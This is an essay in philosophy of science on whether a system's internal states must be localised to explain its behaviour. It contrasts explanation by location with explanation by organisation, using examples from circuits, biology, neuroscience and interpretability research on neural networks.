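# Must Internal States Be Localised to Explain a System's Behaviour? Explanation by Location and by Organisation

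## What is the difference between explaining by location and explaining by organisation?

Explanation by location and explanation by organisation are two ways to account for what a complex system does. Someone who explains by location finds the part or ingredient responsible for a property. Someone who explains by organisation shows how the parts connect, when each one acts and how they affect one another to do together what none of them does alone. Philosophers of science have argued about the difference since at least the 1970s, mostly with examples from biology and psychology. It now also matters in interpretability, where researchers study the insides of AI models to find out why the models behave as they do.

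An internal state is a condition inside a system that varies over time or between systems and affects what the system does. Examples include a battery's charge, an animal's hunger and, on some views, a person's belief. Localising a state means assigning it to a particular part, region or direction of the system. The dispute is over whether someone must localise a state before using it to explain behaviour.

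### Opium and a ring of inverters

Opium puts people to sleep because it contains morphine. The German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated the compound in the early nineteenth century, and morphine makes people drowsy without the rest of the opium. This clearly explains more than the "dormitive virtue" cited by the doctors in Molière's joke, which is only a learned name for the power to induce sleep. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Cummins uses the joke to criticise the theory that explaining something means bringing it under a law. He holds that a law only restates in general terms what happens, without explaining why or how.

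Morphine is a better explanation of why opium puts people to sleep than a dormitive virtue, because a chemist can extract morphine, weigh it and withhold it. But Ylikoski points out in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that direct localisation, which assigns a whole capacity to a single component, doesn't explain how the component produces the effect, even when it succeeds in identifying the component. The same question then arises one level down, and we have to ask why morphine puts people to sleep. The answer involves receptors on nerve cells and what happens to the signals between those cells, so by then the explanation is largely about organisation.

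The second case starts there. An inverter is an electronic gate with one input and one output, each of which carries either a 0 or a 1. It outputs the opposite of its input after a short delay, here 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Connect three of them in a ring, so that A drives B, B drives C and C drives A. No set of values satisfies all three gates at once: if A is 1, then B must be 0, so C must be 1, so A must be 0. The ring therefore never settles, and its outputs run through this cycle:

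| Time (ns) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One trip through three inverters turns a 1 into a 0, so a change has to go round twice before A returns to its original value. The period is 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 ns. With five inverters it is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 ns.

Two of the same gates in a loop do something else altogether. If A is 1 then B is 0, and B's 0 keeps A at 1. The reverse arrangement is just as stable. The pair stays in whichever of the two conditions someone puts it in, and so it holds one bit of memory. (In the idealised model, two gates that start with equal outputs would flip together for ever. In a real circuit some small difference soon tips them one way or the other.)

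A single inverter with a steady input neither oscillates nor holds a bit. The ring's oscillation therefore can't be traced to one oscillating gate, the way opium's effects can be traced to morphine. A voltmeter can still read the bit in the two-gate loop at A's output or, inverted, at B's, and removing either gate destroys the memory. An experimenter who read the bit at A, removed A and saw the memory fail would be wrong to conclude that A stores the bit, even though both observations were accurate.

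Organisation explains why the ring oscillates at all, but the question of why it oscillates slowly may call for an explanation by location. Suppose a ring of three has a period of 100 ns instead of 60. The period is twice the sum of the delays, so the delays must add up to 50 ns, and perhaps one gate is taking 30. A technician would look for the slow gate and replace it. If that gate were B, "B is slow" would be a good explanation.

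### When a whole is the sum of its parts

Haugeland (1978), in *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, argued that cognitive psychologists, unlike mathematical physicists, do not explain mainly by quantitative laws. He described how they explain intelligent behaviour partly by distinguishing morphological from systematic explanation. A morphological explanation of an ability cites a structure and what the things in that structure can do. For example, a bundle of optical fibres carries a picture from one end to the other because each fibre carries a spot of light and the fibres lie in the same order at both ends. The fibres need not affect each other. In a systematic explanation, the ability comes from organised cooperation, in which what each part does depends on what the others are doing, as in the inverter ring. Opium fits neither category well, because saying only that it contains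 morphine does not cite a structure. Haugeland's distinction is therefore best taken as one between two grades of organisation.

In *Aggregativity*, William Wimsatt (1997) asks what it would take for organisation to make no difference. He calls a property aggregative when the whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and sets four conditions for this. First, the property must stay the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for one another. Second, adding or removing parts may change its amount but not its kind. Third, it must survive taking the whole apart and putting it back together. Fourth, the parts must not help or hinder one another in any way that affects it. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, sets out these conditions and applies them to a glass of gin. The gin's volume meets them, since stirring doesn't change it and pouring or sipping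 only raises or lowers it. The circulatory system's delivery of oxygen to the tissues does not meet them, because kidneys do not pump blood, hearts do not filter it, and few changes to the layout would leave the system working.

The ring gives a more mixed result. Swapping two identical inverters has no effect, but rewiring them does. Adding two inverters only changes an amount, lengthening the period from 60 to 100 ns, but adding one changes the kind of thing the circuit does, because a loop with an even number of inverters can settle and hold a bit. Three disconnected gates do not oscillate. Each gate also drives the next, which the last condition excludes. So the oscillation is not aggregative, although the total delay round the loop more or less is, because it is the sum of the gates' delays. That is why it made sense to look for a slow gate.

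Wimsatt expects such mixed results. A property can meet the conditions to different degrees, and can meet them when the system is divided up one way but not another. He also identifies emergence with the failure of aggregativity. An emergent property in this sense depends on how the parts are organised, and a scientist can still explain it by describing the parts and their organisation. In later work Wimsatt allows that the four conditions may not be fully independent of each other, and warns that an approximation can easily make a property look aggregative when it isn't. The properties he counts as aggregative are mostly conserved physical quantities such as mass. If he is right, nearly everything that a biologist or an AI researcher wants to explain depends on organisation to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how much it does than whether it does.

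The location of parts still matters in an explanation by organisation. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon, and Craver divides this organisation into active, spatial and temporal relations. The heart can circulate blood because it lies between the vessels that bring blood in and those that carry it away, and because its chambers fill and empty in the right order. Describing a part's place in such a layout is different from claiming that one part, by itself, has the property we are trying to explain.

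How much we can learn by studying a system's parts one at a time also depends on a property that the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon called near decomposability. In Ylikoski's account of the idea, a system is nearly decomposable when interactions within its subsystems do more to determine the components' properties than interactions between subsystems do. Simon's example was heat in a building. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so for an hour or so one can study each room as if the others did not exist. The inverter ring is also nearly decomposable. The transistors inside a gate determine that it inverts and roughly how long it takes, and only a single signal on a wire passes between gates. An engineer can therefore measure each gate separately on the bench and work out the 60 ns on paper.

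A system can be easy to take apart, and each part easy to understand in isolation, even though no single part has the behaviour to be explained. Near decomposability makes explanation by organisation possible for people, whose cognitive capacity is limited. Ylikoski considers it an open question whether people could understand how a system without it works.

All this assumes that we know what counts as a part. Haugeland later proposed that a component is a relatively self-contained portion of a system that interacts with other components only at interfaces, points of contact where the interactions are well defined, reliable and relatively simple. The wires of the ring fit this definition. Aizawa, in *Haugeland on Systems*, objects that anatomists speak of the muscular system although the muscles of the eye have no such contact with those of the calf. A common function and mechanism seem to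 unite them instead. One reader replied that the muscles of an arm, together with its bones and tendons, are a far better example of a system. Biologists evidently divide bodies in more than one way, and whether a state has "its own part" can depend on which division one uses.

### Three claims in one question

The question of whether internal states must be localised conflates three claims. The realisation claim is that each internal state is realised by something in the system, so the state cannot change unless something physical or computational changes with it. The separate-part claim is that each state has its own part of the system. The location-first claim is that we must know which part that is before the state can explain anything.

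Hardly anyone disputes the realisation claim. The bit in the two-gate loop consists in voltages, and nobody thinks it could flip without a change in them. The main caution is that some properties that look internal also depend on the surroundings. Wimsatt's example is fitness, which biologists inadvertently treat as a property of organisms, or even of genes, when it is a relation between an organism and its environment.

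The separate-part claim is harder to assess because it can be read weakly or strongly. A defender may say that in the two-gate loop, the pair of gates is the part. This is reasonable, since on a chip with a million such loops, each bit has its own pair and an engineer can point to it. But if any collection of components can count as a part, up to the whole system, the claim adds nothing to the realisation claim. To add something, it must say at least that the part is smaller than the whole and that other states do not share it. The three-gate ring counts against this stronger claim, because it passes through six different states every 60 ns and the same three gates realise all six. Some defenders of localisation require much less. Ylikoski requires components that researchers can study separately, but he does not require a function to occupy one continuous region or a region that does nothing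 else.

Two imaginary calculators in Cummins's paper bear on the location-first claim. One multiplies digit by digit, as children learn to do at school. The other adds a number to itself over and over, so it takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as to multiply by 12. The first calculator's time instead goes up in steps with the number of digits. Someone could tell the two apart by timing them, without opening either one, and could explain the second machine's timing by saying that it keeps a running total and updates it once per addition. The running total is an internal state, and the explanation works without anyone knowing where in the machine it is.

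Cummins then adds a third machine, which multiplies in some other way, calculates how long repeated addition would have taken, and times its answers to match. The explanation by running total would now be false, and timing the answers might never reveal this. Very large numbers might expose the difference, if the machine could not calculate the false delays fast enough. Someone might also manage to disable the timing function and leave the multiplication intact, but they would need access to the inside of the machine. So even where an explanation does not mention location, knowledge of location can be part of the evidence that the explanation is true. This role is considerable, though weaker than the one the location-first claim gives it.

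Cummins separates the analysis of a capacity from the analysis of the thing that has it. In an electronic schematic, for example, each symbol stands for any object with a certain capacity, whatever it is made of. Designers of artefacts tend to give each function its own component because that makes faults easier to find and repair, but other systems may not be organised this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* stresses, however, that his account has two stages. One first breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities and then shows what physical structure realises them, and the explanation is complete only with both. A defender of the location-first claim can say that the analysis alone is only a sketch of an explanation, while an opponent will say that an incomplete explanation still explains something. The same disagreement appears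 throughout the literature on mechanistic explanation and in the debate over whether a belief must be a separate state inside the believer.

### The parts of a neural network

In a brain, a state might be located in a cell, a group of cells or a region. The candidates in an artificial neural network are different. Each neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the neuron outputs 0. With inputs 2 and 0, it outputs 1. This output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. Training sets the weights, which ordinarily stay fixed afterwards, while the activations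 change with each input. Similarly, the wiring of the inverter ring stays fixed while its voltages change.

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, often several dozen. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's. At the end, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers with a copy of the model can read every weight and activation, while no neuroscientist can measure a living human brain this completely.

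Anyone explaining by location still has to decide what counts as a place. It might be a single neuron, a whole layer or a direction, which is a fixed pattern of proportions across many activations. With only two neurons, "the first rises by 2 whenever the second rises by 1" is a direction, which can be drawn as a line on graph paper. With thousands of neurons, there is room for a great many directions, and each neuron can take part in many of them, much as each inverter takes part in all six states of the ring.

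## Does a scientific explanation have to assign each function to a part?

Many philosophers of biology think a scientific explanation must assign each function to a part, at least by the time the explanation is finished. These philosophers, called mechanists, hold that explaining a behaviour means describing the mechanism that produces it. Most of their opponents draw on psychology or the mathematics of change over time, both of which contain explanations that seem to succeed without mentioning any parts.

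### Learning from failed localisations

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how biologists search for mechanisms. In Ylikoski's summary, they treat decomposition and localisation as heuristics, shortcuts that save a great deal of effort but can fail, and that fail systematically when their assumption that the system is nearly decomposable is false. A biologist can start from the top, by splitting a capacity into simpler operations, or from the bottom, by dividing the body into physical parts. Localisation then matches the operations with the parts.

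Scientists usually start by supposing that one part does the whole job, as they did with fermentation. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast turns sugar into alcohol without living cells. He attributed this to a single enzyme, which he called zymase. About ten years later Arthur Harden and William Young forced the juice through a fine filter. Neither the filtered liquid nor the residue fermented sugar alone, but they did when mixed again. Biochemists eventually explained fermentation by a dozen enzymes that act in sequence, helped by smaller molecules that carry phosphate and hydrogen between reactions. Each enzyme catalyses its own reaction, and none ferments sugar by itself. Bechtel and Richardson call this complex localisation, in which scientists keep dividing a task until the operations are simple enough to match with parts.

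Ylikoski argues that researchers can learn more from a failed localisation than from a successful one if the hypothesis was simple. A complicated hypothesis can go wrong in so many ways that researchers learn little from its failure. When a simple one fails, the researcher has either divided the task into the wrong operations or not divided it far enough. If localisation keeps failing, the description of the phenomenon may be wrong. Cummins, with Pierre Poirier and Martin Roth, suggested that "the visual system" may be a collection of largely independent systems, most of which guide quick movements and contribute nothing to a conscious picture of the scene. Someone looking for the part that does the seeing would then fail because there is no single function to assign.

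The last resort is to conclude that the system doesn't divide into components at all. Ylikoski resists this conclusion for the brain, and gives two reasons. He says that the evidence already rules out the extreme view that any region can do the work of any other, and that nobody has much idea how to study a system that can't readily be decomposed. The second reason concerns what researchers know how to do. It justifies continuing to look for parts, since the method has a good record and no rival offers comparable guidance, but it can't show that the parts exist, or that an explanation is defective until someone has found them.

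### Craver's test for a component

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a way to tell whether a candidate part belongs to a mechanism, which he called mutual manipulability. A biologist checks whether the candidate is physically part of the system, whether changing what the candidate does changes the behaviour of the whole, and whether changing what the whole does changes the candidate's activity. For example, the heart passes all three checks as a component in the delivery of oxygen to the muscles. It is physically part of the body, a drug that slows it reduces the oxygen that reaches the muscles in hard exercise, and it beats faster when a person runs on a treadmill and the body has to deliver more oxygen.

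Each direction rules out a different mistake. Stopping someone's heart will stop them reading, but starting to read barely changes their heartbeat, so the heartbeat is a background condition of reading and not a component of its mechanism. Hard mental arithmetic can make a person's palms sweat, but stopping the sweat with antiperspirant doesn't affect their arithmetic, so the sweat is a by-product.

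The third step has a logical problem. On the theory of causation that Craver relies on, a proper experiment changes an effect only through its supposed cause. But nobody can change what a whole body is doing without changing what some of its parts are doing, because the activity of the whole consists in theirs. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) called such interventions "fat-handed" because they change both levels at once. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 by reinterpreting the test. On their reading, the treadmill changes the input to the mechanism, and the experiments show that the heart's activity lies on the causal route between that input and the output. This reading seems better, and it describes what experimenters already do.

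Passing Craver's test shows that a part belongs to a mechanism, but not what the part contributes. All three gates in the inverter ring would pass, though none of them oscillates by itself. A part may also contribute to several capacities at once. The test therefore supports looking for parts, but not the claim that each state or function has its own part.

### Explaining a capacity without naming parts

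If someone stares at a bright lamp and then looks at a wall, a patch of colour seems to lie on it. The patch seems to shrink as they walk towards the wall. Cummins explained this by functional analysis, his method of breaking a capacity down into simpler ones. The person can register that something is there, register the size of its image on the retina, estimate its distance, and work out its size from the image size and the distance. The lamp's mark on the retina stays the same size, so the patch's apparent size changes only with the estimated distance. A patch that covers two degrees of the visual field looks about 10 cm wide on a wall three metres away, and about 5 cm wide at a metre and a half.

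No brain region appears in this explanation. Weiskopf points out in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that the simpler capacities, such as estimating the distance, belong to the person rather than to parts of the person.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver (2011) argued that an analysis like this is a sketch of a mechanism. It describes what some components must do but not what they are, and it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone supplies the missing details. They applied this to explanations by internal states as well as by sub-tasks, reasoning that a state has to be a state of something. If psychologists and neuroscientists are describing the same mechanism at different degrees of completeness, psychologists can't treat findings about the brain as irrelevant to their work.

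Weiskopf's case for the opposite view answers an earlier version of the objection, from Craver's book. As Weiskopf reconstructs it, functional analyses name no components, accounts that name no components only redescribe the phenomenon or say how it might come about, and neither of these explains anything, so functional analyses don't explain. He rejects the second premise by separating two questions. Whether a model describes how a system actually works or only how it might work is a matter of evidence. The model's accuracy and level of detail determine whether it is a sketch or a complete model. A model that names no parts can do well or badly by either standard.

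A psychologist might analyse a child's ability to do long division as the ability to copy numbers, multiply, subtract and so on. To confirm the analysis, the psychologist needs evidence for those abilities that is independent of the division they are supposed to explain. If the analysis is right, a child who can't multiply by seven should make mistakes when dividing by seven. If the child makes mistakes elsewhere instead, the psychologist can conclude that the analysis is false without a brain scan. More evidence of this kind can turn a guess about how the child might divide into a well-supported account of how the child actually does it.

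Weiskopf judges how much a model explains partly by how many questions it lets us answer about what would have happened in other conditions. He separates this from the ability to control the system, because astrophysicists can explain why the gas around a black hole behaves like a viscous fluid even though they can't manipulate it. We can use the afterimage analysis to work out what the patch would look like from twice as far away, or to someone tricked into misjudging the distance, but not what would happen after a stroke in a particular part of the brain.

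Piccinini and Craver are therefore right that information about parts would usually improve a functional analysis, but an analysis without it isn't a failed attempt at another kind of explanation. One complete answer to why the patch shrinks is that its apparent size depends on distance and the distance has fallen. A harder case for them is a psychological model that fits the evidence but whose components don't correspond to any parts of the brain. Weiskopf thinks such models exist. He objects that calling them sketches confuses leaving something out, which is often harmless, with getting something wrong. If he is right about the cases, adding detail couldn't complete the model, because there would be no parts for its components to stand for. A mechanist has to say either that the model is false or that it describes a real pattern at a level where its components don't correspond to parts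 of the brain.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder went further in 1995, arguing in *What might cognition be, if not computation?* that a system can behave intelligently without containing any representations. His example was James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine's flywheel turning at a steady speed while the steam pressure and workload changed. A computer could do this by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the steam valve. Watt instead used a spindle geared to the flywheel, with two hinged arms that have metal balls at their ends. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the wheel slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

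Van Gelder described the arms with this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, t is time and ω is the speed of the engine. n gives the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r measures the friction at the hinges. The left-hand side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward push from the spinning, the second the pull of gravity and the third the drag of the hinges.

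When the arms have settled, dθ/dt and d²θ/dt² are zero. The equation then reduces to cos θ = g/(l n² ω²), if the spindle turns fast enough to lift the arms. With arms 20 cm long and n equal to 1, the arms hang straight down until ω exceeds 7 radians per second, or about 67 turns a minute. They settle at about 40° when ω is 8, 53° when it is 9 and 61° when it is 10.

So far ω has been a fixed number, as if the arms were disconnected from the valve. In a working engine, the angle of the arms sets the valve, which controls the flow of steam and so changes ω. A second equation, which van Gelder only outlined, describes how the engine's speed depends on the valve. When the two equations are coupled, a rise in speed lifts the arms, which reduces the flow of steam and brings the speed back down.

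Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine, for several reasons. People who explain how the governor works don't talk about representations, and he saw nothing to gain if they did. The angle matches the speed neatly only once the device has settled, and a sudden change in load upsets the match. Most importantly, the arms and the engine affect each other continuously and at the same time, a relationship he called "much more subtle and complex than the notion of representation can handle". The device also has no separate steps in which it turns one representation into another, so he concluded that it doesn't compute in the sense that a digital computer does.

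Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the arm angle does represent the engine's speed, whatever word engineers use. On his account, a representation stands in for something on behalf of a user, and here the valve uses the information that the angle carries about the flywheel. He argues that we can't understand why the device works if we ignore this. The imperfect match between angle and speed isn't a problem for his account either. He agrees with the philosopher Ruth Millikan that a radiation alarm represents radiation leaks because of its job in the system that uses it, even if no leak ever occurs and every alarm it gives is false.

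Bechtel also divides the governor into three components that work on different principles. Steam pressure and the resistance of the load determine the speed of the flywheel, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. Van Gelder's equations reflect the same division, though he draws the opposite conclusion from them. The first describes the arms at a given engine speed, and the second describes the engine at a given valve setting. The governor can be divided into parts even though its motion is continuous in time.

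Bechtel is more convincing than van Gelder about decomposition. He is less convincing about representation, as he partly concedes by calling the governor a not particularly interesting case. His standard for representation is so low that the float in a toilet cistern would probably meet it. He also distinguishes what a representation stands for from its format, and van Gelder may well be right that nothing in the governor resembles the symbols of a computer program. The example does show that a state can have a clear location even when the mechanism's main function does not. The angle can be read off the arms, but regulating speed takes the whole loop and stops if someone cuts the loop anywhere.

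### When the parts drop out

Van Gelder's followers had better examples than the governor. Wag both index fingers from side to side so that they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually go faster. At some point most people switch, without meaning to, to a pattern in which the fingers move inwards together and outwards together. People who start with the second pattern keep to it at any speed. In 1985 Haken, Kelso and Bunz modelled this with an equation for the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

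dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

In the mirror-image pattern φ is 0, and in the windscreen-wiper pattern it is half a cycle, or π. The numbers a and b are positive, and b shrinks relative to a as the fingers speed up. If a small disturbance ε moves the fingers away from the windscreen-wiper pattern, then φ = π + ε and the equation becomes approximately dε/dt = (a − 4b)ε. If 4b is greater than a, the disturbance dies away and the pattern holds. Once 4b falls below a, even the smallest disturbance grows until the fingers reach the mirror-image pattern. The same calculation around φ = 0 gives dε/dt = −(a + 4b)ε, so a small disturbance there always dies away, which is why nobody switches in the opposite direction.

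Relative phase is not a state of either finger, and the model doesn't include muscles or nerves. On the usual view, as Zednik (2011) describes it, dynamical models explain behaviour by bringing it under a mathematical law, whereas computational psychology explains it by finding mechanisms. He argued that many dynamical models do describe mechanisms, but he classed the finger model as an explanation by law. David Kaplan and Craver (2011) refused to count it as an explanation, since they require the variables of an explanatory model to correspond to things in the mechanism. Judged by how many questions it answers, the model is a partial explanation. It explains why the switch is sudden and goes only one way, given how a and b change with speed. It doesn't explain why a and b change that way, and to find out we would have to look at the nerves and muscles.

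Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, turned such doubts into a general argument against mechanism. They hold that localisation and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and argue that systems neuroscience, the study of how large groups of nerve cells work together, contains explanations that violate both. So mechanists must either broaden their notion of mechanism to cover such explanations or accept that some explanations in biology are not mechanistic.

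Mechanists answer that their concept of a mechanism has always included organisation. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's 2005 definition, which Ylikoski quotes, includes the components, their operations and how the components are organised. A function that belongs to no single part is therefore not a counterexample, because the organisation of the parts can account for it. This reply handles cases where simple localisation fails, but it is less effective where decomposition fails. Scientists can't say how operations are organised unless they can say what the operations are. If what each part does depends so heavily on all the others that nobody can describe its contribution, there are no definite operations to organise, and the definition no longer applies.

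In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel proposes a compromise he calls weak modularity. He rejects the radical holism that some dynamicists favour and argues that a system can have components even when dynamical analysis is needed to understand how they behave together. The governor is such a system. Perhaps most brains are too, but showing this would take evidence about brains. Silberstein and Chemero's first option, broadening the definition of "mechanism", would end the disagreement over the word but wouldn't provide that evidence.

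Some explanations cite only the pattern of connections between parts and leave out what the parts do. Philosophers call them topological explanations, and the oldest example is the city of Königsberg, where seven bridges once joined four pieces of land. One of these, an island, had five bridges, and the other three had three each. Nobody could find a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once, and in the 1730s the mathematician Leonhard Euler showed why. Whenever walkers pass through a piece of land, they use two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. Only the pieces of land where the walk begins and ends can therefore have an odd number of bridges. There can be at most two of these, but in Königsberg all four had an odd number.

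Suppose someone tried to find which bridge makes the walk impossible by closing them one at a time. Closing any of the seven leaves one fewer bridge at each of its ends, so two places have an odd number of bridges instead of four, and the walk becomes possible. Each bridge makes a difference, but the obstacle can't be traced to any one of them, and knowing how the bridges were built or which is the longest would not help.

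A mechanist can point out that bridges are parts and their layout is organisation, so Euler described a mechanism but left out its activities. The mathematics also permits inferences in both directions, though only one of them explains. Someone who had crossed every bridge in another city exactly once in a single walk could infer that no more than two places there had an odd number of bridges, but the walk would not explain the layout. We know that the layout explains whether the walk is possible because we know that bridges constrain walkers, which is a causal fact that the graph leaves out. Even so, Euler's answer depends on the arrangement, and assigning a function to each part would add nothing to it.

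### Parts and mechanisms in neural networks

The dispute continues in writing on AI. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation of a model's behaviour as one that describes internal variables and causal pathways in a way that is localised, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by intervention. "Localised" means that it identifies components or features, and "compositional" means that the pieces fit together into a circuit. On this definition, someone who predicts a model's behaviour perfectly without identifying any component or feature has not given a mechanistic explanation of it.

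A state can meet this requirement without having a part of its own in the strong sense. Zhao distinguishes components, the places where the network computes, from features, the variables it computes with. A feature can be a direction in the activations, and Zhao expects that it will often be spread over many neurons. A state spread across a whole layer can therefore count as localised. Since the requirement is part of a definition, it determines only what Zhao will call mechanistic, not whether explanations that don't meet it can still explain.

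Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies Bechtel and Richardson's method to deep networks more directly. A researcher divides the network's task into operations, assigns them to neurons, layers, circuits or patterns of activation, and may then recompose the results into a working model of the whole. In his account, researchers who localise a function commit themselves to the view that something in the system really performs it, even if they have only inferred that the component exists. He treats artificial neurons as mathematical abstractions of things that ultimately belong to the hardware. "Place" in a network therefore means a position in the structure of a computation. Unlike a nerve cell, the same artificial neuron can run on different chips at different times.

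Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, emphasise organisation. They argue that most methods for explaining AI account for one decision at a time, for example by highlighting the part of an image that influenced it, and don't reveal how the system works as a whole. One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it mattered but doesn't explain why. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to images and to written words, which makes the mistake easy to understand and similar ones easy to predict. The example supports looking inside the network, but it also shows how far explanation by organisation can depend on location, because the researchers learned how CLIP handles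 words and pictures by finding particular neurons and working out what they respond to.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to the idea that interpretability is only about looking inside. They borrow Bechtel's advice to look "down" at the parts, "around" at how the parts are organised, and "up" at the larger system and surroundings in which the mechanism operates. They argue that careful studies of behaviour can help researchers decide what mechanism to look for and rule out candidates, especially when the studies probe unusual cases and look for characteristic patterns of breakdown. A high benchmark score seldom helps in this way, because many different algorithms could achieve it. Cummins's calculators, which can be told apart by how long they take to multiply, are a simple example of the kind of behavioural evidence they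 mean.

Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one correct decomposition. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. The number of features it finds depends partly on the experimenter's choices, and what looks like one feature in a short list may split into several in a longer one. Many researchers take this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features, but Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single true set, just as biologists can describe an organism in terms of its organs, cells or molecules without asking which description is the real one.

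Some decompositions are still better than others. A supposed feature is a poor candidate on anyone's view if changing it has no predictable effect on the model, and Williams and colleagues themselves want to judge decompositions by how well they support prediction and intervention. But two decompositions could both pass this test. One researcher might find a single direction for a state where another finds three more specific ones, and which part really corresponds to the state would then depend on what the explanation was for.

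## What has the search for localised functions in the brain found?

Neuroscientists have found that many functions depend on some parts of the brain much more than on others, but they have rarely found one part that performs a whole function by itself. They have studied damaged brains, switched chosen cells on and off, and recorded from thousands of cells at once. They can answer different questions about location with each method, and some of the longest disputes in the field began when someone mistook the answer to one question for the answer to another.

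### Broca's patients

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca met a dying patient called Leborgne, who for about twenty years had been able to say little more than "tan", although he seemed to understand other people. After Leborgne died, Broca found damage centred on the lower part of his left frontal lobe. Later that year he found damage in nearly the same place in a second patient, Lelong, who could say only five words. Broca concluded that people need this region, now called Broca's area, to produce speech.

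Many physiologists doubted that such functions were localised at all. As *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* recounts, Pierre Flourens had argued in 1824 that exciting one point of the nervous system excites every other, and Friedrich Goltz defended a similar view in a debate with David Ferrier in 1881. Goltz showed a dog that could still walk and see after he had removed much of its cortex, the brain's outer layer. Ferrier showed a monkey that had lost the use of its right arm and leg after he removed a small area on the left side of its brain. Other scientists examined the animals' brains and found that Goltz had removed less than he believed, and the debate seemed to settle the matter in favour of localisation.

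Ferrier chose which part to remove, whereas Broca had to work with whatever damage disease had caused. In 2007 Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned the preserved brains of Leborgne and Lelong and found that the damage went much deeper than the surface Broca had described, into fibres that connect the front of the brain with the back. Neurologists have found that damage confined to Broca's area usually causes only a brief loss of speech. The two men may therefore have lost their speech partly because the damage cut connections between regions. Cutting a wire in the inverter ring stops the oscillation just as removing a gate does, and Broca could not have distinguished damage to a region from damage to its connections.

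### Lashley's rats

The American psychologist Karl Lashley wanted to know where a rat's brain stores a habit. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes an experiment in which he trained 19 rats in a maze, destroyed between 14 and 50 per cent of the cortex, and then tested whether they still knew the way. If one area had held the memory, damage there should have done the most harm, but Lashley found no such area.

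Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, reported a much larger experiment from the early 1930s, on rats that learned mazes after their operations. They used 127 rats with damaged cortex and 60 without. Each rat learned one of four mazes, which had 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys, and almost all of them then learned a fifth maze with 8. Electrical contacts in the floor recorded the errors, and whoever mapped a rat's lesion (the damaged area) did so without knowing how the rat had scored. These are the average errors in the fifth maze:

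| Cortex destroyed | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |
| 40–49% | 964 |
| 50% or more | 950 |

Very few rats had lesions of 40 per cent or more, so the last two figures are unreliable. Lashley and Wiley fitted the curve E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698L) to the results, where E is the number of errors and L is the percentage of cortex destroyed. The curve gives about 155 errors for a 20 per cent lesion and 312 for a 30 per cent lesion, so errors roughly double with every ten percentage points of cortex destroyed. They attached no importance to the curve's exact shape, but they saw no sign of a threshold below which damage does no harm.

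Lashley summed up results like these in two principles. According to mass action, the harm depends on how much tissue the animal loses. According to equipotentiality, any part of an area can do the work of any other part, so it doesn't matter which part the animal loses. Lashley (1930) concluded in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* that memory belongs to the total mass of tissue, not to individual cells.

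The evidence for mass action was much better than the evidence for equipotentiality. To test equipotentiality, Lashley and Wiley selected rats whose lesions lay mostly in one area and averaged about 16 per cent of the cortex. In the fifth maze, rats averaged 154 errors if the damage was to the motor area, 156 if it was to the visual area, and 173 if it was to the area for touch and other body senses, but only 92 if it was to the auditory area. Each group had just 11 to 14 rats, and scores varied widely within groups. The standard deviation in the motor group was about 200 errors, so its average is uncertain by about 60 errors in either direction. An experiment this noisy could easily have missed a large difference, so the similar averages can't show that the areas matter equally.

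Lashley did not think that every function was spread out in this way. His earlier work had shown an all-or-nothing relation between some abilities and particular areas. For example, rats' ability to see patterns did not decline steadily as they lost more visual cortex.

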